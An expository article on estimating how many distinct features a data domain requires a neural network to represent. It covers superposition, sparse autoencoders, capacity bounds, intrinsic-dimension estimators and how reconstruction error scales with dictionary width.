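# Estimating how many distinct features a data domain requires a model to represent

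## What is being counted, and how many features a layer could hold

A neural network that continues a Python program must track many properties of the preceding text, such as whether a bracket is still open, what type a variable has, and whether the current line is a comment. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, call such a property a feature if the network represents it internally. The number of features a network needs should depend on its data. Code, mathematics, medical text and photographs are different domains, each with its own distribution, and a domain might require thousands of features or billions. Researchers have to estimate this number because they cannot measure it directly.

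The number of features a domain requires matters mostly because it affects how much compute is needed to list them. The standard tool for listing a network's features is the sparse autoencoder. The experimenter has to choose its size before training, and large ones take a lot of compute. If a single domain needed far fewer features than a general model handles in total, a complete list for that domain might be feasible even where a complete list for the whole model is not. Existing estimates come from the geometry of a network's internal states, the rate at which sparse autoencoders improve as they grow, and checks on whether larger ones still find anything new. All of them depend on what counts as a feature, and the phrase "number of features" has several meanings that give very different answers.

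### Features as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer produces an activation, a vector of n numbers. Most work on counting features assumes the linear representation hypothesis, under which each feature i has a fixed direction wᵢ in the space of activations, and the activation h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value fᵢ for that token.

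h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_F w_F

Here F is the total number of features. On any one input, only k of the feature values are nonzero, because a single passage usually covers few topics. Experiments support this picture. Linear classifiers trained on activations can detect properties such as sentiment, and shifting an activation along a feature's direction changes the model's output in the expected way. Some features are exceptions, such as the days of the week, which seem to lie on a circle rather than along a line.

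At most n directions in an n-dimensional space can all be perpendicular. If a network represents more than n features, some of their directions must overlap, so a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the others. This is called interference, and representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest possible case, in which a layer with one dimension stores two features. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). The layer stores both in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder can then estimate f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h), where ReLU is a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. These estimates are correct unless both features are on, in which case h = 0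 and both estimates are 0.

With p at 1%, that happens on one input in 10,000. The decoder then explains about 99% of the variance of each feature (the exact share is 1 − p/(1 − p)), and its total expected squared error is 2p², or 0.0002. Giving the whole dimension to one feature and treating the other as always off gives an error of p, or 0.01, which is fifty times larger. A purely linear decoder does badly because any multiple of h that follows f₁ also responds to f₂. The best such decoder explains half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the two are. So the one-dimensional layer holds two features when read with the first decoder but, at any strict tolerance, none when read with a linear one.

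This depends on features being rare, and a second small example shows what happens when they are not. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) represents the primaries red, green and blue as three arrows 120 degrees apart in a plane. Any colour that mixes at most two of the three has its own point in the plane. If all three may be present, different colours can share a point. For example, a dark red with components (1/3, 0, 0) lands on the same point as a salmon with components (1, 2/3, 2/3), so no decoder can tell them apart.

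Counting what single neurons respond to is a poor way to estimate F. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which prompted much of the interest in superposition but does not establish that it occurs. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie on perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, each of two neurons responds to both features, even though the directions do not overlap and no information is lost. Such mixed neurons also appear in small models with spare capacity, as an accident of random initialisation.

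### How a sparse autoencoder lists candidate features

Unlike in the small cases, the directions in a trained network are unknown, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way to guess them from activations alone. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea behind this, which is that a whole dataset may span a huge number of concepts while a single sentence or image contains very few. An SAE is itself a small network and works in these steps.

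The experimenter first records activations from one layer while the model processes a large body of text. For each activation h, the encoder multiplies h by a matrix with N rows and adds a bias, which produces N numbers. A sparsity rule then sets nearly all of them to zero. The N units are the latents, and the few left non-zero are the active ones. The decoder holds one direction in activation space for each latent; it multiplies each direction by that latent's value, adds up the results and adds a constant offset. The sum is the reconstruction, ĥ. In symbols,

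z = σ(Uh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

where σ stands for the sparsity rule and the columns of D are the decoder's directions. Together these directions make up the dictionary, and N is its width. Training adjusts U, D, b and c to make the squared distance between h and ĥ small, and the part that remains is the reconstruction error. The average number of active latents per input is the sparsity, or L0.

SAEs use several sparsity rules, and the choice of rule affects the feature count. The original method adds an L1 penalty, λ(|z₁| + … + |z_N|), to the loss. This penalty falls whenever the latents shrink, even if the same ones stay active, so training settles on values that are too small. Gated SAEs avoid this by separating the decision to activate a latent from the estimate of its size. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest values on each input, so the experimenter sets L0 directly.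 BatchTopK applies the same selection across a batch of inputs, so a complicated sentence can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Matryoshka SAEs train a nested series of dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own, to prevent feature absorption, in which a narrow latent activates in place of a general one.

The loss function matters at least as much. Plain reconstruction loss trains an SAE to capture whatever varies most in the activations, whether or not the model uses it. End-to-end SAEs are instead trained to preserve the model's output when the reconstruction replaces the activation. In one case that Shi and colleagues describe, an ordinary SAE had 593 latents near a single high-variance direction, while an end-to-end variant had two, a difference of a factor of about 300. Scrambling that direction after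 the first token barely changed the model's output.

Some latents also never activate. These dead latents can make up 90% of a very wide dictionary if the experimenter takes no precautions. In an SAE with 16 million latents trained on activations of OpenAI's GPT-4, a better initialisation and an extra loss term that trains dead latents on the remaining reconstruction error reduced the share to 7%. A dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were alive.

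Many papers call latents "features". Peng and colleagues do so, and use "concept" for a property that a person can put into words. When counting, it is safer to distinguish latents from features, because a given latent may not correspond to anything the model represents.

### What "number of features" can mean

Shi and colleagues reviewed fifty open questions about superposition and feature recovery. They think three of them, including "How many features does a model have?", need restating before anyone can answer them. This section follows their distinctions and adds one at the start.

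The features being counted are properties of the data. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as any function that assigns a number to a text, so a feature exists whether or not a model has learned it. That definition alone puts no useful limit on the count, because it includes properties such as "contains a seven-letter word followed by a comma". A domain can require a definite number of features only relative to some task, such as predicting the next token to a given accuracy, and the number may change with the accuracy.

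Under the weakest standard in the survey, a layer represents a feature if some decoder given the layer's activation predicts the feature better than a decoder without it. This standard is easy to meet and can lead to large overcounts. A linear map can read every pairwise combination of inputs (such as "A and B are both on") from suitable random, untrained networks, so a successful probe on a trained network may have found something the network never uses.

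A stricter count includes only the features that a given decoder can recover. It requires a fixed list of features, an error tolerance and a class of decoders. Shi and colleagues define the packing degree as the largest number of overlapping features that one decoder can recover within the tolerance, divided by the number of dimensions. For the two features in one dimension, it is 2 if any decoder is allowed and 0 if only linear ones are. This is probably the cleanest definition of how much superposition a layer contains. They found no published value for any trained network. Computing one requires the list of features, which researchers are still trying to find.

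Storing a value is also different from computing one. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies how many new features a network can compute from existing ones when both are in superposition. The argument is mostly about description length. If one architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of F pairwise combinations by changing only its weights, those weights must hold enough information to specify the list, which takes at least on the order of F log F bits. A network of n neurons with a fixed number of layers has on the order of n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, F can be at most on the order of n²/log n. For n = 4,096, that is one or two million, ignoring constant factors.

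This ceiling is far tighter than any limit on storage, but it does not quite apply to real models. The bound concerns an architecture that could perform every task in a family, and a network that computes one particular set of features may need fewer parameters. Still, the bound suggests that the number of parameters is a better guide than layer width to how many features a network can compute.

The last meaning is the width of a dictionary, N, which researchers choose when they train it. The documentation of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, warns that 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features, since many of the latents probably overlap. One latent in a small dictionary can also become several narrower ones in a larger dictionary (feature splitting), so N can grow while the set of features stays the same.

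There may be no true number of features if dictionaries of different sizes can describe the same activations equally well. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves a theorem that partly addresses this concern. It assumes that activations are sparse sums over a well-behaved dictionary and that the data cover the combinations of features thoroughly. Any other efficient dictionary that describes every activation perfectly must then use at least twice as many features as the true one on some input. A dictionary is efficient if no other beats it on both size and the number of features needed per input. Under these assumptions, F is well defined, and a rival dictionary can be recognized by its larger k. Real SAEs leave some reconstruction error, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

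### Why the width of a layer barely limits the count

It would be convenient if n put a useful cap on F. The oldest relevant result is the Welch bound. For F unit-length directions in n dimensions, at least one pair must overlap (have an inner product, ignoring sign) by

√((F − n) / (n(F − 1))) or more.

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a short proof of a more general version. The proof uses an F-by-F table of how strongly each feature's readout responds to each feature's direction, scaled so that each readout responds to its own feature's direction with strength 1. The diagonal therefore sums to F. The table has rank at most n because every entry passes through only n dimensions, and the squared entries of a table with that rank and diagonal must sum to at least F²/n. The diagonal contributes F to this sum, so the remaining entries contribute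 at least F²/n − F, which is cross-talk that no linear readout can avoid.

The problem is that the bound flattens quickly as the number of features, F, grows. In a layer with n = 4,096 dimensions, a million features force an overlap of at least 0.01559, and a thousand times as many raise that minimum only to 0.01562. However large F gets, the bound never exceeds 1/√n, or 0.015625.

How close a real dictionary comes to this minimum cross-talk also doesn't show whether it has the right number of directions, because random directions come close to the minimum too. Borobia and colleagues measured 40 released decoder matrices, most of them from SAEs, with between 4.5 and 85 times as many directions as dimensions. All had more cross-talk than the minimum, by 0.6% to 20%, while random matrices of the same shape had almost exactly the minimum.

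Because k features are active together and their interference adds up, the real constraint is that the width n must be large enough for a decoder to recover all k values, not the overlap between pairs. A standard result in compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, is that a width of order k log(F/k) is enough if the decoder may search for the sparsest explanation of the activation. Below roughly that width, the usual search method fails abruptly. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that several authors have used this threshold to estimate the capacity of superposition.

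A network's next layer, however, takes weighted sums rather than running a search. Garg and colleagues therefore asked how wide a layer must be for a single fixed linear map to read every feature to within an error ε, on every input with at most k active features. One construction assigns each feature a random direction, with the width n large enough that every pairwise overlap stays below ε/k. With k features active, the total interference on any reading is then below ε. Random directions reach an overlap of μ once n is of order (log F)/μ², so setting μ = ε/k gives a width of order k² log F for a fixed error. They also proved that the k² factor is necessary for any arrangement, up to logarithmic factors. Giving each readout a bias and an activation function does not reduce the required width much.

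The k becomes k² when the guarantee must cover the worst combination of features. On a typical input, the k contributions to the interference have mixed signs and largely cancel, so the total grows like √k. An adversary who knows the directions can pick features whose contributions all have the same sign, and then the total grows like k. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find the same gap in the number of active features a ReLU readout can handle. For well-spread directions, that number is about n/log F on random inputs but only about √n in the worst case. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also works out the constants for random inputs.

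Take k = 64, a value of the size that experimenters often choose for L0. The formulas then give these widths, with natural logarithms.

| Readout | Formula for n | F = 1 million | F = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse search, before constants | k ln(F/k) | 620 | 1,060 |
| Sparse search, typical non-negative inputs | 2k ln(F/k) | 1,240 | 2,120 |
| Thresholded linear read, random inputs | k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(F − k)))² | 4,240 | 5,560 |
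| One linear map, every input, before constants | k² ln F | 56,600 | 84,900 |

The choice of readout changes the required width by a factor of up to 90. The number of features matters much less, since going from a million to a billion requires 30% to 70% more width across the rows of the table.

Solving the formulas for the number of features makes the problem clearer. With n = 4,096 and k = 64, sparse search, with its factor of 2, allows about 5 × 10¹⁵ features. The table's formula for the thresholded read allows about half a million, but it is a first-order approximation. For finite sizes, Li and colleagues replace the square roots with exact quantiles of the normal distribution, which increases the figure to some 400 million. Halving k to 32 pushes the corrected figure past 10²⁰. The true value of k is unknown. The only available value is the L0 of some sparse autoencoder, which the experimenter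 set directly or through a penalty.

Counting bits does not give a tighter limit on how many features a layer could hold. Identifying which 64 features are active takes roughly 900 bits if there are a million features and roughly 1,500 if there are a billion, while an activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits.

Capacity arguments are also unlikely to help much here because they contain no term for the domain. A layer has the same n whether the network processes Python or poetry, so any difference in the number of features they need must come from the data and from what the layer has learned in training. Estimates have to start there. Networks also need not use all their capacity. In toy models, training drops features that contribute too little to the loss. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Yıldırım of a transformer that forecasts time series, in which much of an enlarged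 dictionary stayed inactive and widening the dictionary changed the model's performance by 0.2% on average. Yıldırım concluded that the model could forecast competitively without superposition.

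## Intrinsic dimension as a measure of a domain's complexity

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent coordinates needed to describe the set near any one point. A wire coiled in a room has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single number, the distance along the wire, fixes a position on it. A sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, whether flat or crumpled. A model's activations are points in a space with thousands of dimensions, but their intrinsic dimension might be much lower. If activations for Python code had a much lower intrinsic dimension than activations for fiction, one might naturally conclude that code requires fewer features.

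Intrinsic dimension can be estimated from a sample of activations and the distances between them, without a dictionary. Researchers have published measurements for many genres of text and a few for code, mathematics and images, but converting those measurements into a count of features is much harder than making them.

### How distances between neighbours give a dimension

Most estimators rely on how volume grows with distance. If the points have roughly even density, the number of them within a distance r of a given point grows like r^d, where d is the intrinsic dimension. Doubling r takes in twice as many points on a wire, four times as many on a sheet and 1,024 times as many in ten dimensions. In high dimensions, most of the points in any ball therefore lie near its edge, at almost the same distance from the centre. More similar distances from a point to its neighbours therefore indicate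 a higher dimension.

The two-nearest-neighbour estimator (TwoNN) uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ to a point's nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the density is even, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds any value x above 1 with probability x^(−d). Writing S(x) for the share of points whose ratio exceeds x, this gives

d = −ln S(x) / ln x

and the experimenter can fit d to the ratios in the sample. Half the points should have a ratio above 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten. In 100 dimensions it is 1.007 and in 1,000 it is 1.0007, so high dimensions are hard to tell apart.

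The maximum-likelihood estimator, which Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel introduced in 2004, uses the nearest q neighbours. (Papers usually write k for this number, but here k is the number of active features.) At a point x whose j-th nearest neighbour lies at distance r_j, the estimate is

d(x) = (q − 1) / [ln(r_q/r₁) + ln(r_q/r₂) + … + ln(r_q/r_{q−1})]

TwoNN is the special case q = 2, as Schulte and Rügamer (2026) note in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*.

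Suppose a point's four nearest neighbours lie at distances 1.00, 1.10, 1.16 and 1.20. The three logarithms are ln(1.20/1.00) = 0.182, ln(1.20/1.10) = 0.087 and ln(1.20/1.16) = 0.034. They add up to 0.303, so the estimated dimension is 3/0.303, or 9.9. If the distances are much more spread out, at 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.0, the same calculation gives 2.5.

Estimates at single points are noisy, so experimenters combine many of them, and the result depends on how they do it. Suppose four points have ratios r₂/r₁ of 1.02, 1.05, 1.10 and 1.25. Averaging the logarithms and then inverting gives a dimension of 10.3. Inverting each logarithm first and then averaging gives 21.5. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) lists both as accepted ways to combine the estimates.

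Two other estimators appear often in work on language models. GRIDE compares the distances to farther neighbours, such as the 16th and 32nd, which makes it less sensitive to noise and lets the experimenter choose the scale. The persistent-homology estimator joins all the points into the tree with the shortest total length and infers the dimension from how that length grows with the number of points. For M points in d dimensions, the length grows like M^(1 − 1/d).

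### Typical values in language models

Joshi and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimension in 28 open-weight models, using multiple-choice questions and simple arithmetic as prompts. Each prompt contributed one point per layer, the activation at its last token. The estimates ranged from about 5 to 37, while the layers themselves had 768 to 4,096 dimensions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the TwoNN estimate peaked between 19 and 22 in each of six models with 768 to 2,048 dimensions.

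The estimate of about 20 dimensions for language depends on which points the experimenter collects. *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models* (2026) also found low-dimensional activations while models were processing prompts. But the same models' vocabulary embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each token before any context is added, had an estimated dimension close to the full width of the layer.

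### Genres of text and prediction loss

Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, compared the intrinsic dimension of texts across genres. They started with 261,758 texts by people and language models, and kept 172,750 after dropping those with fewer than 150 tokens and those whose dimension estimates were unstable or outside the range 2 to 18. They treated the activations of all the tokens in a text as a cloud of points and estimated its dimension with persistent homology, mainly using Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters.

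Scientific and technical sources had mean dimensions of 7.5 to 8, with medical papers from PubMed the lowest. News and encyclopaedia articles averaged 8 to 9, and essays, opinion and fiction averaged 9 to 10.5. The order of the sources was nearly the same in two other models. In a separate set of 189 texts, each in three versions of increasing difficulty, the mean rose from 9.5 for the elementary versions to 12.5 for the advanced ones. Even the elementary versions scored above research papers, so dimension does not measure how hard a text is for a human reader.

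Much of the difference between genres seems to come from repetition. Dimension was higher in texts with a varied vocabulary and lower in texts whose sentences repeat each other's words, as scientific prose does with its technical terms. It changed little when the team destroyed a text's meaning but preserved its pattern of repetition. The team also searched a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents and found that the ones most associated with low dimension, with correlations of around −0.3, were most active on scientific text. Adding the direction of one of these latents to the model's activations made its writing more formal and academic.

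Pedashenko and colleagues found that the correlation between a text's dimension and the model's prediction loss, which measures how hard the text is to predict, nearly vanished once they controlled for the text's length. They argue that dimension depends only on the shape of the cloud, while the uncertainty of a prediction also depends on how many words the model's output layer places nearby. A passage can lie in a region crowded with synonyms, which makes the next word uncertain, without having a more complicated shape.

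Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, came to the opposite conclusion. They took 2,244 texts from the Pile, a training set with 22 sources, cut each to its first 1,024 tokens, and applied GRIDE to each text's tokens in four models with 6.7 to 8 billion parameters. Dimension correlated strongly with prediction loss, and text length cannot explain the correlation because every text had the same length. Neither study settles the question, and some of the disagreement may come from the choice of estimator or from the code and other material in the Pile that is quite unlike prose.

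Shuffling a text's tokens has similarly inconsistent effects. Viswanathan and colleagues found that it raised the dimension of a cloud of tokens from one text. They note that Cheng and colleagues, who built their cloud from the last tokens of many different prompts, found that shuffling lowered the dimension. The two clouds are different objects, and neither one's dimension is obviously the dimension of the domain.

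### Code, mathematics and images

In the clearest measurement of code, its dimension is lower than that of prose. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related quantity, the correlation dimension, which measures how quickly the number of pairs of points closer than r grows with r. The researchers removed comments from 30 to 50 source files in each of C, Java and Python, so that no ordinary English remained, and ran the files through a 7-billion-parameter coding model. All three languages averaged about 5.0, against about 6.5 for natural text. Individual files varied by more than this gap, from 3.85 for a Python test file to 6.27 for a C file.

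Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, trained small language models on general web text, on SQL database code, and on TinyStories, a synthetic collection of children's stories. Their theory predicts that a model's error falls as a power of the amount of training data, with an exponent of 2/(2 + d), where d is the data's intrinsic dimension. TinyStories had the lowest dimension, and error fell fastest on it, followed by SQL and then web text. All three exponents were within 0.02 of the prediction. A similar theoretical argument predicts how fast a sparse autoencoder's error falls as its dictionary widens.

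That tests the dimension only loosely. Web text had an estimated dimension of 15.6, which predicts an exponent of 0.114, but any dimension from 13 to 19 would predict an exponent within about 0.02 of that. The estimates also depend on the model. Havrilla and Liao estimated a dimension of 15.6 for the Pile with a model of 410 million parameters and 20.0 with one of nearly 13 billion. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), which used GPT-2's activations, likewise found a lower dimension for TinyStories than for Wikipedia and web text, but it describes such estimates as only "a coarse proxy for data complexity".

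The evidence on mathematics is weaker. *The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) compared maths, law, science and programming problems in two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The maximum-likelihood estimate of intrinsic dimension was between 15 and 25 in every domain. A second measure, the number of perpendicular directions needed to capture 95% of the variance, differed far more, at about 100 for code, 236 for science and 501 for maths. But each problem contributed one point, and there were 7,473 maths problems and only 164 coding problems. Because 164 points can vary in at most 163 directions, the second measure could not have exceeded 163 for code.

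In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected an activation at every step of the solutions that models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen3, wrote for grade-school maths problems. The activations' intrinsic dimension fell in the middle layers. Joshi and colleagues, who collected one activation per prompt, usually found a peak there when they measured the output of each layer's feed-forward block.

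*The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) infers the dimension of data from how a model's loss falls as its number of parameters grows. If loss falls with the number of parameters to the power −α, the dimension should be 2/α. Published curves then place maths below video and video below language. The dimension of language is about 5.7 with the exponent from the 2022 Chinchilla study, in which the researchers scaled up data together with model size. It would be 26 with the older exponent of 0.076 that Havrilla and Liao list for GPT-2. The paper attributes the difference to large models that had too little training data. The ordering of domains is therefore uncertain, because the estimate for language varies by a factor of more than four.

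For images, Havrilla and Liao cite intrinsic dimension estimates of about 20 for two sets of small or uniform pictures, CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) and CelebA (faces), and about 40 for the more varied ImageNet. Experimenters can compute these estimates directly from pixels but have to pass text through a model first, so the estimates do not show that images are two to four times as complex as prose.

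### The number of parameters needed to learn a task

Some papers use "intrinsic dimension" differently, to mean the smallest number of trainable parameters with which a given model can learn a task. In this sense, each point is a setting of the model's weights, not an activation.

Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to written reasoning in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*. They prepared solutions to one set of grade-school maths problems in 14 styles, from bare answers to step-by-step explanations and Python programs. They then trained Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on each style using low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They varied the size of those matrices over 30 settings to find the smallest number of trainable parameters that reached a fixed training accuracy.

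Solutions written as programs, which the computer then executed, needed 1.5 million parameters, and short explanations needed 3.9 million. Answers alone needed 5.2 billion, which is more than the model has (the added matrices can be larger than the ones they modify). Inserting two irrelevant steps into the short explanations raised their requirement to 533 million. Solution styles that needed fewer parameters also produced models that were more accurate on new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Solution length predicted accuracy much less well, with a correlation of 0.31.

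This measures how much a model that already represents a great deal must change to produce one kind of answer. It is useful for choosing training data, but it doesn't show how many features mathematics requires, because the result varied by a factor of 3,500 on the same problems.

### Why dimension follows k and not F

The linear picture shows how intrinsic dimension relates to the number of features. In this picture, each activation is a sum of k active feature directions out of F. Activations with the same k active features lie in the k-dimensional space spanned by those features' directions, and a different selection of features gives a different space. The activations for a whole domain therefore lie on a collection of k-dimensional pieces, with up to one piece for each possible selection.

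A finite collection of pieces has the dimension of its highest-dimensional piece, a standard result that Schulte and Rügamer use in their argument. Adding more pieces of the same dimension does not raise it, so a thousand wires form a one-dimensional set, just as one wire does.

Suppose that a domain consists of separate topics, each with its own k features, and that the sample includes enough inputs on every topic that each point's nearest neighbours share its topic. The TwoNN estimator would then give these results.

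| Features F | Active features k | Topics | Median r₂/r₁ | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1.072 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 1.072 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 1.035 | 20 |

Multiplying the number of features by 100 leaves the ratios exactly as they were, while doubling k doubles the estimate.

Real features combine more freely than this. There are about 3 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 features from 1,000, and about 3 × 10⁸³ ways to choose 10 from a billion. The dimension is 10 in both cases, but no sample could cover so many pieces. A point's nearest neighbours will usually lie on other pieces that share some of its active features, so the estimate will depend on the sample size and on which features tend to occur together, as well as on k. F may have some influence through these overlaps, but the formulas can't be used to recover F from the estimate.

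The published values look low even as estimates of k. Most lie between 5 and 25, while experimenters often give a sparse autoencoder 64 active latents per input. The two figures may still be compatible, because neighbouring activations probably share many features whose values barely change between them, and such features add nothing to the local dimension.

The genre comparison also ignores variety between texts, because Pedashenko and colleagues estimated the dimension of each text separately and then averaged. A thousand abstracts about a thousand different diseases could have the same average dimension as a thousand abstracts about one disease, although the first set would surely require more features. PubMed papers had the lowest dimension of any source, but it would be odd to conclude from this that medicine needs the fewest features.

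Measures of the whole cloud do not solve the problem either. Pedashenko and colleagues found signs that a text with a local dimension of about 10 spreads over about 60 perpendicular directions, because the cloud curves. The number of perpendicular directions cannot exceed the layer's width, n, however many features the layer represents in superposition.

### Whether the estimates measure dimension at all

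Schulte and Rügamer argue that the usual estimators do not track the dimension of a network's activations even approximately. Researchers have long known that the estimates run low when the true dimension is high, and many treat them as a lower bound. Low estimates could still be compared with each other if the bias were consistent, but Schulte and Rügamer give a short proof that it is not.

Almost every operation in a neural network is Lipschitz, which means there is a limit on how much it can stretch the distance between two points. A Lipschitz function can never increase the dimension of a set. It cannot spread a line into a sheet, for example. The true dimension must therefore stay the same or fall from each layer to the next, yet estimates typically rise through the early layers, so at least some of the comparisons between layers must be wrong. Schulte and Rügamer confirmed the rise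 with 10,000 Wikipedia prompts in three language models, and also in image models, even within single categories of picture.

A language model has a finite vocabulary, so the possible finite texts form a countable set, and so do the activations they produce. A countable set of points has dimension zero, so under the strict definition code and fiction both have an intrinsic dimension of zero. Any useful notion of dimension for text has to refer to a particular scale, at which the separate points look like a continuous shape.

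Scale helps explain why an estimate can rise. If points are scattered along a very narrow ribbon, they look like a line at the spacing of the sample. If a layer then stretches the ribbon's width until it becomes a square, the estimate will climb from one to two, although the true dimension was two all along. Schulte and Rügamer interpret their data in a compatible way. In the early layers of the language models, distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards one and the estimates up. The estimates also rose and fell with a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over different directions. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimators mostly reflect this spread.

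Their proof concerns layers, so it does not rule out comparing two domains within one layer. But Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, found that uneven sampling can reverse the result of such a comparison. In a model from the Qwen3 family, nouns appeared to have a higher dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they limited both classes to 25 words with 400 examples each, prepositions came out higher.

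To find out why, they built sets of 10,000 passages that each ended in a noun, and varied the number of different nouns from 1 to 10,000. A model's activations for the same word in different contexts tend to cluster together. If each noun has more examples than q, the number of neighbours the estimator uses, a point's neighbours can all be examples of the same noun. The estimate then measures how context changes the activations for one word, and it is higher for sets with fewer different nouns. If each noun has far fewer than q examples, most neighbours must be other nouns, so the estimate measures how different words are arranged and is higher for sets with more different nouns.

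With M passages, the switch begins when the number of different nouns reaches M/q. For 10,000 passages, that is 625 nouns when q = 16 and 78 when q = 128. The formula has no adjustable parameters. It matched the results in all eight models that Osman and colleagues tested, and it also matched when they used the maximum-likelihood estimator instead of GRIDE. The clustering weakened in the last layers, but the switch still occurred at the predicted number of nouns.

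Osman and colleagues cite Schulte and Rügamer's critique without contesting it, and there appears to be no published rebuttal. They do defend the common finding that the estimate rises and falls around the middle layers. This pattern appeared whether the neighbours were the same word or different words, so they regard it as a real property of how models organise activations. Schulte and Rügamer also think the pattern is real, and object only to calling it intrinsic dimension.

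Code, scientific prose and fiction differ greatly in how many distinct words they use and how often they repeat them. That difference alone could produce a lower estimate for code or science, so a fair comparison would at least need to match the domains on vocabulary and on the number of examples per word. Osman and colleagues add that specialised text may form tighter clusters than general text for other reasons, which would be harder to control for.

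## Predicting the count from how reconstruction improves with dictionary width

Intrinsic dimension mostly reflects how many features are active at once, so it does not determine the total number. Sparse autoencoders come closer to a count because their dictionaries list candidate features one by one. If a layer represents F features, a dictionary with fewer than F latents must omit some, and one might expect its reconstruction error to stop falling once the width N reaches F. An experimenter could then estimate F by training wider and wider dictionaries until the error levels off.

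The published scaling curves have no such corner. Reconstruction error falls smoothly as a power of dictionary width, towards a constant well above zero. Estimating the number of features from such a curve requires a theory of what the extra latents do.

### The measured curves

The best-known fit comes from OpenAI. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK dictionaries with up to 16 million latents on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They measured error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is useless. For dictionaries trained until further training stopped helping, the error E followed

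E = A N^(−s) + B

where all three constants depend on the number of active latents, k:

A = 0.61 k^0.26, s = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k, B = 0.27 k^(−0.085)

The first term shrinks as the dictionary widens. B is the floor, the error that would remain at unlimited width. The formula gives these values:

| Active latents k | Exponent s | Floor B | Error at 16 million latents | Extra width to halve the part above the floor |
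|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.299 | 71 times |
| 64 | 0.192 | 0.188 | 0.261 | 37 times |
| 128 | 0.221 | 0.177 | 0.231 | 23 times |

With 64 active latents, the floor makes up 72% of the error at 16 million latents, and halving the other 28% would take about 600 million latents. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their largest dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. They also found that reaching the same error takes a wider dictionary for larger language models, and that widening the dictionary reduces error more slowly in those models.

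Training to convergence takes a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues also fitted the lowest error for a given amount of compute. The 2025 conference version of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives this as 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084), where C is the compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. By this formula, halving the part of the error above 0.09 takes about 3,800 times the compute.

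Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic used similar curves in *Scaling Monosemanticity* to plan three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Their training loss, which included an L1 penalty, also fell roughly as a power of compute. As compute increased, the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. All three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active per token.

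The share of dead latents in those dictionaries rose from 2% to 35% to 65%, so 32 times the width yielded only about 11 times as many working latents. Gao and colleagues' training method kept nearly all latents alive at a width of 16 million, so the rise in dead latents doesn't show that Claude was running out of features.

Similar exponents appear outside language models' own layers. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports width exponents of 0.12 to 0.18 for embeddings, which each summarise a whole text in a single vector. The exponents rose with k, as they did for GPT-4.

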